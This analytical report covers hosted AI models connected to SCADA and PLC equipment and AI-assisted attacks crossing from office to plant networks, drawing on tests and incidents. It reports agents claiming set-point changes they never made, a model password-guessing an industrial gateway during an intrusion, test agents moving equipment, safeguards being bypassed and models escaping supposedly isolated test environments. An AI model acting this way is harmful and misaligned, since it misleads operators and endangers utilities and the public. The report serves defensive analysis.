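Even at a medium-impact control centre, the existing standards don't stop a utility from keeping its SCADA server on site and sending readings to a hosted model that falls outside the 15-minute test. The model can then return its answers to the operators, and what happens next depends on what the utility has authorised the software around the model to do.

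## Authorised connections between hosted AI and control equipment

An owner can connect a hosted model to a plant in three common ways, and the choice determines what a wrong answer from the model can affect. A fourth design runs the model on site and needs no outside connection.

| Design | What leaves the plant | What comes back | What can stop a wrong command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to staff | Copies of readings | A recommendation on a screen | The person who decides whether to follow it |
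| Checked set points | Readings, at regular intervals | New values for a few chosen set points | A local controller with fixed limits |
| Agent with connectors | Whatever the agent requests | Any command the connectors support | The connectors' settings and the permissions of their logins |
| Model on site | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever checks the owner has installed |

When the model is used for advice, the copy of the historian in the buffer network sends it readings. The model might recommend a chlorine target of 1.1 milligrams per litre before a hot weekend, and a chemist decides whether to enter it. This design works even through a data diode.

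With checked set points, the model sends a number back to software in the plant. Engineers have decided in advance that this number can set only the chlorine target, and the local controller rejects any value outside 0.5 to 1.5.

An agent has more freedom because it chooses which values to read and which commands to send. It does this through connectors, which are programs that let a model use other software or devices. A connector at the water works might give the agent access to the chlorine target, but also to the command that stops the pump.

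### Google's cooling system

Google was using checked set points by 2018. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy on data-centre cooling, and operators carried out the recommendations themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, August 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly from the cloud. The trade publication Cooling Post explains the cycle.

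1. Every five minutes, the cloud system takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy consumption.
3. The system picks the combination that uses the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints.
4. It sends those actions to the data centre, where the local control system verifies them and then carries them out.

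Google's AI system for data centre cooling had eight safety mechanisms and stayed under the operators' supervision, according to ITOps Times. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that a person could take over if an action looked too risky, and that energy savings were around 30%. When operators exited AI control, the site's ordinary automation resumed.

So a hosted model was controlling physical equipment over a network, with the owner's approval, eight years ago. The case is a weaker guide to what a water works should do. Google owned both the cloud and the buildings, so it didn't have to trust another company with its pumps. The neural networks could only choose among cooling actions that engineers had defined, and they were not language models. If the local checks had failed, the servers would probably have overheated, whereas a similar failure at a water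 works could make drinking water unsafe.

Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls this the industry's most visible use of machine learning in data-centre operations and credits it with a 40% cut in cooling energy. Google first published that figure in 2016, when people still carried out the system's recommendations, so it doesn't measure the effect of direct control.

### Products announced and systems in use

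There is little public documentation of hosted AI changing set points at commercial sites in 2025 and 2026, apart from Google's cooling systems and the optimisation software behind virtual power plants. Companies have published far more about products they plan to sell.

Inductive Automation (2025), which makes the SCADA platform Ignition, announced a connector for AI models in September 2025. PTC offers one as a public preview in its industrial software ThingWorx (Khokhar, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) public preview in ThingWorx 10.1*). Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a partnership on AI agents in July and expected the first offering in September. The OPC Foundation (2026), which maintains the industrial communication standard OPC UA, plans to convert more than 430 of its data models into formats that suit AI agents. These announcements are good evidence that suppliers expect demand,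 but they don't show that any model is controlling equipment.

Inductive Automation reports in a forum thread, *MCP Module Early Access*, that about 75% of the early users who filled in its download survey use Claude Desktop, a program that connects to Anthropic's hosted models. The most common purpose, at about 80%, was help with project development, such as writing scripts and building operator screens, followed closely by data analysis and live troubleshooting. Many of these installations are probably test systems, and one user who shared some tools advised against using them in production. But most respondents were controls and automation engineers, the people most likely to have logins to real plants.

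### From a sentence to a set point

These connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP connector gives the model a list of functions, called tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. For example, the chemist at the water works might type "lower the chlorine target to 0.8" into a desktop AI program.

1. The desktop program sends the sentence and the list of tools to the hosted model.
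2. The model returns a structured request to use the tool for writing values, with the name of the set point and the number 0.8.
3. The desktop program passes this request to the connector, which runs on a computer that can reach the SCADA server.
4. The connector checks its own settings, logs in to the SCADA server and translates the request into a protocol the server supports.
5. The SCADA server sends the new set point to the PLC, and the connector returns the result to the model.

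The desktop program opens the only internet connection, which goes out to the model's provider, so a firewall that allows only outbound connections doesn't block the model's commands. The connector holds the plant login, so the model never logs in directly.

The tools in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) correspond to whole machine functions that OPC UA makes available. A single short request could therefore start a sequence of movements rather than just change a number.

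Desktop programs often ask the user to approve each request before passing it on. This puts a person between the model and the pump, as in the advice design, but that person may have to approve dozens of harmless read requests before a write request appears, and may stop checking them closely.

### Which connectors can write

Inductive Automation's connector comes with no tools, so each site decides what an agent can do. If an engineer writes a tool that changes a set point, the agent can change that set point. The company's sample configuration uses a wildcard that exposes every tool in a project. The company describes the wildcard as useful for testing, and an engineer can list individual tools instead. The early-access version has no official support.

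Independent developers have published connectors with very different defaults. Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server*, also for Ignition, can read live values once someone gives it the address and login of a running system. Its tools for writing values and running scripts stay off unless someone starts the server with an extra option. Nodeblue warns that these tools can "actuate real equipment" and recommends them only for non-production systems or for users who fully understand what the agent can touch. One option turns on both, so an owner who wants an agent to adjust one set point must also let it run scripts on the SCADA server.

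Several other connectors restrict writes. *plctap*, which works with several makes of PLC, leaves out its write tools until the user enables them and logs every write, and the user can't turn the log off. *Industrial-AIOps* puts writes through a change-approval process with a trial run and an undo function. *wago plc mcp server* can change a controller's device parameters but not the inputs and outputs of its control program. Proxus' *MCP in manufacturing* describes a commercial product with read tools and a single write tool.

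Other connectors allow write access more freely. daedalus's *mcp-snap7* lists functions for both reading from and writing to Siemens PLCs, and *Modbus MCP Server* advertises that agents can actuate devices through it. According to PolicyLayer's *ThinkPLC-MCP*, 9 of the 23 tools in another PLC connector can modify data, with no built-in limits. PolicyLayer sells a product that adds such limits, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the count is easy to check.

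No public figures show how many plants use any of these programs. A safe default prevents accidents, but an engineer with the authority to turn the feature on can still do so.

The control platform's own permissions are therefore at least as important as the connector's. A training video from Inductive University shows that new tags in Ignition (named values such as a pump speed) accept writes unless an engineer makes them read-only. In the forum thread *Anonymous client write access*, a user found that Ignition 8.3 blocks writes from anonymous OPC UA clients by default, and the reply noted that earlier versions did not. The owner of the water works could give the connector its own login with permission to write only the chlorine target, although an engineer in a hurry is more likely to reuse an administrator's login. With the restricted login, the connector could not stop the pump, whatever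 tools it offered.

### Fifty commands to a test controller

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in Germany connected five language models to a Siemens PLC with four parameters: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Three were OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 models, and two were open-weight models, which anyone can download, running on a local workstation. Each model received 50 written commands, and a command counted as correct only if every parameter it mentioned ended up with the right value.

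GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 of 50 commands right, GPT-5 mini got 49, and both open-weight models got 45. A gap of three or four commands is too small to show much about which models are better. All of these models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

The most common error was a missing minus sign. When told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 increased it by 10. In other cases a model carried out the same command twice, so an increase of 20 became 40.

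Fixed limits might not catch a missing minus sign. If the chlorine target is 0.9 and the chemist asks to lower it by 0.2, the error would set it to 1.1 instead of 0.7. Both values are within the permitted range of 0.5 to 1.5, so the local controller would accept either. The chemist could catch the error by checking the new value on the operator's screen.

### Fourteen runs on a working plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents on real equipment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant, which several research groups use daily, dries and conditions air for a test chamber using commercial machines and a PLC. One task was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a target band, and the other was to raise the chamber's temperature by 0.6°C.

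Every command went through a separate safety layer, a program that the agents could not change. It checked whether the run allowed that set point, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed something. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and recorded it.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs, including all eight dew-point runs. Most runs used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but some of the dew-point runs used gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model. A hosted language model has therefore changed set points on a working plant with the owner's permission and achieved the owner's goal. But the tasks were small, and the experiment did not compare the agents with a human operator or an ordinary control program.

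The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a set point not allowed in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one would have changed the set point too much in a single step. The refusals reflect less badly on the agents because the researchers had deliberately not told them which set point they could use or what its limits were. In 11 of the 15 cases, the agent requested the chilled-water set point, which should be adjusted together with another one according to the plant's operating knowledge. These requests were reasonable, but the owner hadn't authorised them, and a connector without a safety layer would have sent them to the controller.

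The agents reported on their work less reliably than they controlled the plant. In at least four runs, they reported changes they had not made. One agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five set-point changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the plant. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the data it had received by that point, compared with 4% to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol. An operator who relied on these agents' messages would have been misinformed about the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the record of what happened.

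### Which control loops a hosted model could close

To close a control loop, a model has to receive a measurement, work out a correction and get it to the equipment before the measurement is out of date. Most of the delay comes from the network and the model, and the connector adds very little. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) reports median delays of 1.4 to 7.3 milliseconds for connectors for three industrial protocols, tested against simulated equipment without a language model.

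Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. The time a model takes to answer varies widely with its size and how much it reasons first. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, an agent sent a different command ten seconds after one was refused. This is only a single interval, but it is a realistic figure for a rough calculation. A small, fast model might answer in one second.

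| Grid control | Time available | With a ten-second response | With a one-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | About 5 milliseconds | Can only change settings in advance | The same |
| Generator governor | Continuous local response | Can only change settings in advance | The same |
| Automatic generation control | 2 to 5 seconds | Can only supervise | Might keep up, with little margin |
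| New base points for generators | 5 minutes | Can close the loop | Can close the loop |
| Day-ahead schedule | Hours | Can close the loop | Can close the loop |

Network delay alone rules out a distant data centre for the relay, however fast the model becomes, because the relay detects a fault in less time than a message would take to get there and back.

Automatic generation control is the borderline case. A control centre that sends a correction every four seconds sends 21,600 a day, so if one in 1,000 of a hosted model's answers arrived too late, the centre would miss about 22 corrections daily. A conventional program can also do the calculation almost instantly, so there is no good reason to use a language model for it. A hosted model would be more useful for supervisory control, such as changing which generators take part while the existing program continues to send the corrections.

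Five minutes is ample time for an agent to read several data sources and check its answer before the next base points are due. An agent that needs ten seconds per step could take about 30 steps in that time. Google's cooling system also worked at five-minute intervals.

Many industrial processes are slower still. Engineers describe how quickly a process responds by its time constant, roughly the time it needs to complete 63% of its response to a change. A common rule of thumb is to correct the process at least ten times in that period. The Korean chamber's temperature has a time constant of about three hours, so prompting the agent every ten minutes gave it 18 chances to make corrections in that time. By this rule, a model that responds in ten seconds could control processes with time constants of 100 seconds or more, which include many tanks, ovens and buildings.

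### When the link fails

If the internet connection fails at the water works, the PLC keeps dosing to the last chlorine target it received. This is safe for a while. But if the model had raised the target to 1.2 for a hot afternoon, the works would keep adding extra chlorine after the weather cooled.

The owner can add a timer that returns the target to a normal value, say 0.9, if no new target arrives within two hours. The timer would also help when the connection works but the agent has stopped issuing commands, as in the Korean run where it reported changes it hadn't made. Each target should carry an expiry time, so that one delayed for an hour doesn't take effect when the connection returns.

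A connection that fails halfway through a task is harder to handle than one that fails between tasks. Suppose an agent is switching from pump A to pump B and loses the connection after stopping A. The PLC has followed every command correctly, but neither pump is running. The owner can prevent this by programming the switch into the PLC as one operation and allowing the agent only to start it. The agent then has less freedom, but the sequence no longer depends on the internet once it has started.

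### What the agencies recommend

The main official advice on these designs is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It is best known for warning against letting language models make safety decisions.

The agencies favour the advice design, in which the plant pushes its data out or passes it through an intermediary. Data should move to business networks through one-way transfers and audited buffers. The agencies caution that AI in cloud-based SCADA systems can add delay, and recommend testing for this delay before use.

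The agencies don't rule out AI that controls equipment. They prefer a person in the loop, and they advise owners to add points where people can intervene if AI is changing control logic. An owner should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell later who changed the chlorine target. Google's system would meet much of this advice, but an agent that used an engineer's login would not, because its actions would be logged as the engineer's.

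All of this is voluntary, and the owner decides what counts as a safety decision. Shutting off a pump because chlorine is dangerously high clearly is one. Changing the chlorine target from 0.9 to 1.0 looks like an ordinary operating decision, but a series of such changes could make the water unsafe, so the owner needs to limit the total change as well as each step.

Six of the agencies published further advice in May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) notes that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure. According to an excerpt of the guidance on a privacy forum, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that a person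 should approve high-impact actions. ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance* quotes the agencies as calling human oversight and rigorous monitoring "essential prerequisites".

The May guidance's restriction to low-risk tasks is stricter than the December advice. A water utility that strictly followed the restriction would not let an agent change the chlorine dose, even with a person watching. The December guidance was written specifically for OT and also covers AI agents, so a utility could argue that its more permissive advice applies to the plant. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre says the May guidance is meant for critical infrastructure too, so a cautious utility would follow both.

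### Models that run on site

An owner can avoid the internet connection by running the model at the plant. Hofmann and colleagues did this after their tests on the Siemens controller. They connected an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to a machine that spray-coats bundles of wire. The model ran on a single graphics processor, and other local models converted speech to text and text to speech. An operator could say "start the process, but with 20% higher speed", and the model would change the speed and start the robot.

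Small models can also make up for some of their weakness with better information about the plant. Joo and Kim gave four open-weight models tasks based on the Korean plant's past records. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.737 with a detailed description of the plant, while a model with about 750 billion parameters scored 0.672 without it. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the description largely contained the answers to several tasks. But an operator can often supply that kind of information, and the small model needs far less hardware.

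Companies that don't want an open-weight model can use a commercial one. Google, for example, offers its Gemini models on equipment that can run without an internet connection.

An on-site model still works during an internet outage, keeps plant data on the premises and doesn't change unless the owner installs a new version. The agencies' December guidance recommends asking vendors whether their AI products can run on site. On the North American grid, a utility that runs a model on its own server also doesn't have to get compliance evidence from a cloud provider.

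But running the model on site puts it inside the barriers meant to keep it away from the equipment. A data diode at the plant's edge can't stop it from sending a wrong set point to the PLC. The model can make the same sign errors as a hosted one, and a control network has few checks on messages between its own machines. The owner needs the fixed limits, separate login and independent log just as much as with a hosted model. An on-site agent that can send difficult questions to a larger hosted model also restores the internet connection, perhaps without the network team realising it.

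Network rules govern how a model can connect to control equipment, but they don't determine whether a plant uses AI. An air-gapped plant could still use a locally hosted language model to run its pumps, and a plant with an open internet connection could use no AI.

### Who provides the route

Premise 4, that a hosted model can send commands only where an operator has given it a route, is true of every authorised system here. Google built the connection to its cooling plants, and the Korean researchers gave their agents write access.

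The premise provides little reassurance because operators have good reasons to connect hosted AI to control equipment, and doing so has become easy. In 2018, Google needed its own cloud and a specialised team to do it. Now an engineer with a SCADA login can install a free connector in an afternoon, and the plant manager may never know.

An operator who gives a hosted AI a route to control equipment may authorise more access than intended. A chemist may want help with one chlorine target, but if the connector's login can write to every tag on the server, the operator has technically authorised access to the whole works. An intruder who steals that login, or takes over the computer where the connector runs, gets the same access.

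## Attacks and tests in which AI tried to cross from office to plant networks

An intruder who steals a login or takes over an office computer can leave much of the remaining work to a hosted model, using software to relay the model's commands into the victim's network. The public evidence on whether network separation stops such attacks comes from one well-documented intrusion at a water utility, several laboratory tests and a US government warning about AI-written attack scripts.

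### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an intruder got into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations that lasted from December 2025 to February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help analyse the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes findings from more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

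The intruder used hosted models from two companies. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and improved the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured output in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote had 17,000 lines of code, all based on publicly available techniques. When something failed, Claude revised the code, often within hours.

According to Dragos, the intruder had not set out to attack control equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. The intruder had asked Claude to gather information about the office network, and Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between plant and office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, but within hours of getting into the office network it had identified the gateway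 as a likely way into the plant.

The web page required a single password. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had breached the control systems. The intruder's identity is unknown, and the case doesn't match any group that Dragos tracks.

The artifacts are mostly the intruder's own tools, so they are good evidence of what the model attempted but somewhat weaker evidence that nothing else happened inside the plant.

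### Segmentation, a password or luck

Office computers could open the gateway's login page, so segmentation did not keep the model away from it. The password stopped the attack. There may have been another firewall between the gateway and the PLCs, but the intruder never got far enough to test it.

The role of luck is harder to judge. Suppose 20 utilities had a similar login page, and each had a one in ten chance of using a password on the model's lists. The chance that the model could log in to at least one of them is about 88%. A human intruder might not bother to research and attack 20 small utilities, but an AI agent can do it with little extra effort. With a second authentication factor, the outcome would have depended much less on the utility's choice of password.

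The gateway platform could monitor and control equipment, but a correct guess would have let the model send commands only if the account had permission to do so.

Dragos concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that owners also need to monitor their plant networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and in this case a preventive measure worked. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a large burst of failed logins from an office computer is one of the clearest warnings a defender is likely to get.

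A buffer network like the one at the water works would have given the same intruder fewer options. But a model that took over the planning computer could still have changed the chlorine target within its limits.

### Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a cyber range called Cooling Tower, a practice network where a model can attack a simulated industrial control system without harming anyone. The attack has seven steps, and the model has to get through ordinary IT systems before it can attack the control system. The range therefore tests something close to the crossing from office to plant.

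AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Only the most recent models reliably completed any of Cooling Tower's seven steps, and they averaged 1.2 to 1.4. The best run reached three.

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to complete AISI's other range, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the result doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking control systems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps.

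The models were failing at attacks on office networks, where AI was improving fastest, so any protection those networks gave the plant was unlikely to last.

About a month later, in May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that this improvement came from a later version of the same model, not a new release.

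Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Even if the rate is low, an intruder who can keep trying may eventually succeed. If the true rate is 30% and attempts are independent, five attempts on the same undefended network have about an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

AISI does not seem to have published a Cooling Tower result for any later model, so the May figure is probably out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have almost tripled between May and December, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well above the trend. These tasks test general hacking skills rather than knowledge of control equipment, but it was the general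 skills that the April models lacked.

### Later tests by companies

In October 2026, Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, published the results of a test that covered the whole route from the edge of a network to moving machinery. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory. In one case, a model went from a compromised device at the perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes. The models adapted when blocked, and they moved physical equipment.

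This is the most direct evidence that a model can reach control equipment from outside without an owner's help. How well it applies to real plants depends on how closely the laboratory resembled one, including how well Booz Allen had protected it. The company also sells defences against AI attackers, so it benefits if the results alarm people. Still, complete success in all eight scenarios makes it hard to argue that control systems are too unfamiliar for a language model to handle.

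The security company Frenos tested how well AI models could plan attacks, without having them carry the attacks out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that ten models made 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan from information about potential targets. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%.

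The gap between those two groups is hard to interpret because low scores could reflect either a lack of ability or a refusal to help. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders can't check which explanation applies. A workable plan is also far from a working attack, since real equipment often differs from its documentation.

Tests on individual devices have had more mixed results. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Forescout researchers found Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs of a kind that water utilities use. The researchers found that AI makes such attacks easier, but that significant hurdles remain without human guidance.

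The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that the company had used a fairly simple setup and that a more capable one might have raised the scores. Booz Allen found something similar in a separate test on an office network. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models by itself, but pairing it with inexpensive attack software was enough to invalidate the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Ranking models by how dangerous they are is therefore a poor way to identify dangerous attackers.

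In summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US had Claude Sonnet 4 use a set of ready-made tools to re-create attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of the tools failed, the model switched to another known technique. A utility could use the same method to check whether a new firewall rule blocks an attack that previously worked.

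### Networks with no defenders

Cooling Tower has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. They also start with initial access to the network. In July 2026 AISI still listed the lack of defenders and alert penalties as limits of its ranges. A completed run therefore shows that a model can find and follow a route through a vulnerable network, but not that it could do so against active defenders.

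As a rough calculation, suppose defenders have a 20% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the seven steps. The intruder would get through all seven about 21% of the time. Multiplying that by the 30% success rate on the undefended range gives roughly a 6% chance of success per attempt. Defenders would also learn from the attempts they caught, so an intruder could not simply repeat the attack until it worked.

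Some evidence suggests that AI models make enough noise during attacks for defenders to detect them. The NCSC judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models in several simulated networks and found that they left warning signals under defensive pressure. It concluded that the models were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied a lot between runs, and they struggled with long chains of actions after the first break-in.

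Both assessments are from the first half of 2026, and not everyone shares them. Paul Shaver, who heads OT security at the company Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can already map a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. Thomas made the related point that a human intruder may rush and make mistakes, while an agent can spread the same work over weeks. When a test doesn't penalise noisy activity, a model that looks clumsy in it might behave more carefully if instructed to avoid detection.

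ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen introduced an active-defence product that plants misleading signals across a network to draw AI attackers away from real systems, and that the company's defensive playbooks cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% in testing. This is a vendor's figure for its own methods. The idea is plausible, though, because a model that acts on whatever it reads can waste time on a false lead, and access to a false lead that no employee has reason to touch suggests an intruder.

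The lack of defenders in Cooling Tower is fairly realistic for many plants. Full monitoring of control networks is rare, and a town with a two-person public works department has nobody watching at night. Cooling Tower is probably easier to attack than a large electric utility with a security team, but its assumptions may be fairly accurate for a small water utility with a flat network.

A plant with defences also has to respond in time. The crossing in Booz Allen's laboratory took about 16 minutes, while many organisations need more than a day to detect an incident. An alert that an analyst reads the next morning is useful for the investigation but comes too late to stop a command sent overnight.

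### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, about three weeks after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs (date from Greig (2026), *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), covers five product lines, including some controllers built for safety functions. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools and looked for PLCs exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks.

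The agencies call this "an active threat", but the activity they describe is more limited than factory shutdowns.

| Activity | What the agencies report |
|---|---|
| Searching for exposed or poorly segmented PLCs | Under way |
| Reading data from PLCs | Under way, as reconnaissance |
| Writing data to PLCs | Under way, possibly to test the tools or prepare for later attacks |
| Disrupting a process or damaging equipment | A possible later result |

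The agencies think the attackers were probably studying particular facilities and developing their tools so they could cause disruption later. The advisory doesn't describe any plant losing production or any process becoming unsafe.

The third row deserves more attention than the label "reconnaissance" suggests. Changing an unused value in a PLC harms nobody, but it proves that the attacker's tool can write to the controller. Whatever the purpose of that first write, the attacker could use the same access to change a chlorine set point, and therefore the dose.

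The advisory is limited evidence about hosted models. The agencies say that AI helped write the scripts, but they don't say that a model ran them or chose what to write to a PLC. A person could have saved code from a model and used it without the model. In that case, the code resembles the engineer's PLC program carried in on a laptop, except that an intruder brings it in.

An attack on a PLC that is reachable directly from the internet also doesn't test the separation between office and plant. Besides the usual advice to disconnect such PLCs from the internet, the agencies suggest looking for write commands outside maintenance periods and for connections that look more like an automated script than a human operator. Defenders can take these steps without knowing whether AI wrote the attacker's code.

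### Faster attacks with familiar methods

Dragos and the US agencies broadly agree about what AI adds. In Monterrey, Dragos found that AI reduced the time and skill the intruder needed and helped an intruder with no interest in the plant find it. Dragos found no new techniques and no new ability to manipulate industrial equipment. The agencies likewise say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attack scripts, but that those scripts exploit known weaknesses.

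If this is right, the usual defences remain the right ones. A second authentication factor blocks a login with a guessed password whether a person or an AI guessed it, and a firewall rule that permits only one machine is no weaker against AI software running on another. Dragos also says it has not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in real attacks, and it considers some of the public discussion hype.

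But greater speed and scale can make a familiar method much more dangerous. Many small utilities have been protected partly because they weren't worth a specialist's time. Suppose a skilled intruder needs two weeks to study and break into one water works. That is about 26 targets a year, and a town of 1,700 people is unlikely to be among them. Ten copies of an AI agent, each needing one day per target, could use the same method on 3,650 a year, enough that the town could be among them.

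ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen wants enforceable deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show that they are ready for AI-enabled attacks. This implies that existing security programmes are moving too slowly, even if they contain the right measures. Booz Allen would presumably sell some of the work, but the concern is hard to dismiss, because an owner who plans to add a second authentication factor in three years may be attacked before then.

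The need to understand the physical process might be the best remaining obstacle to serious damage. An attacker can stop a pump with one command, but causing lasting harm without anyone noticing requires knowing how the equipment behaves, which alarms will sound and what the separate safety devices will do. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant. Booz Allen's models moved equipment they had not seen before, which is less demanding than an attack as precise as Stuxnet. But a model that has got into an office network may find the drawings, manuals and alarm lists there. This obstacle will probably shrink, and owners would be unwise to rely on it.

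### Premise 4 and the intruder

Premise 4 says that a hosted model needs an operator to give it a route. Nobody at the Monterrey utility gave Claude one. An intruder opened the way into the office network, and Claude found the gateway by itself. The case doesn't refute the premise outright, but only because the password on one login page stopped Claude from sending commands to the plant.

The laboratory results are less favourable. Booz Allen's models reached control equipment without an operator's permission, but in a test network set up for them to attack. There doesn't yet seem to be a confirmed public case of a hosted model commanding working control equipment at a real plant against the owner's wishes, but that is little reassurance given how quickly models went from completing about one step of Cooling Tower to completing all seven.

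The model needed a person to break in first in Monterrey and, by design, in Cooling Tower. But in Booz Allen's office test, Claude Mythos broke in from outside without any credentials and took control of the network, the only one of 18 models to do so. In a later update, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control in every attempt across both scenarios. In several tests in 2026, models entered outside systems because the environments their testers believed were isolated had real internet access. In one case that Forrester describes, they entered another company's systems.

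The premise also leaves out the model's provider, which can refuse a request or close an account. This gives defenders an advantage when intruders use hosted models, but it is not a dependable barrier. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Intruders can also avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on rented computers. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's tests, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish.

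Premise 4 would be accurate if it said that a model needs a usable route, which somebody must have built or left open. That might be the owner, a contractor who fitted a modem, an employee who reused a password or an intruder who stole one. At a plant with neither an air gap nor an outward-facing diode, the owner's decision not to connect an AI model determines only what the owner's own software will do.
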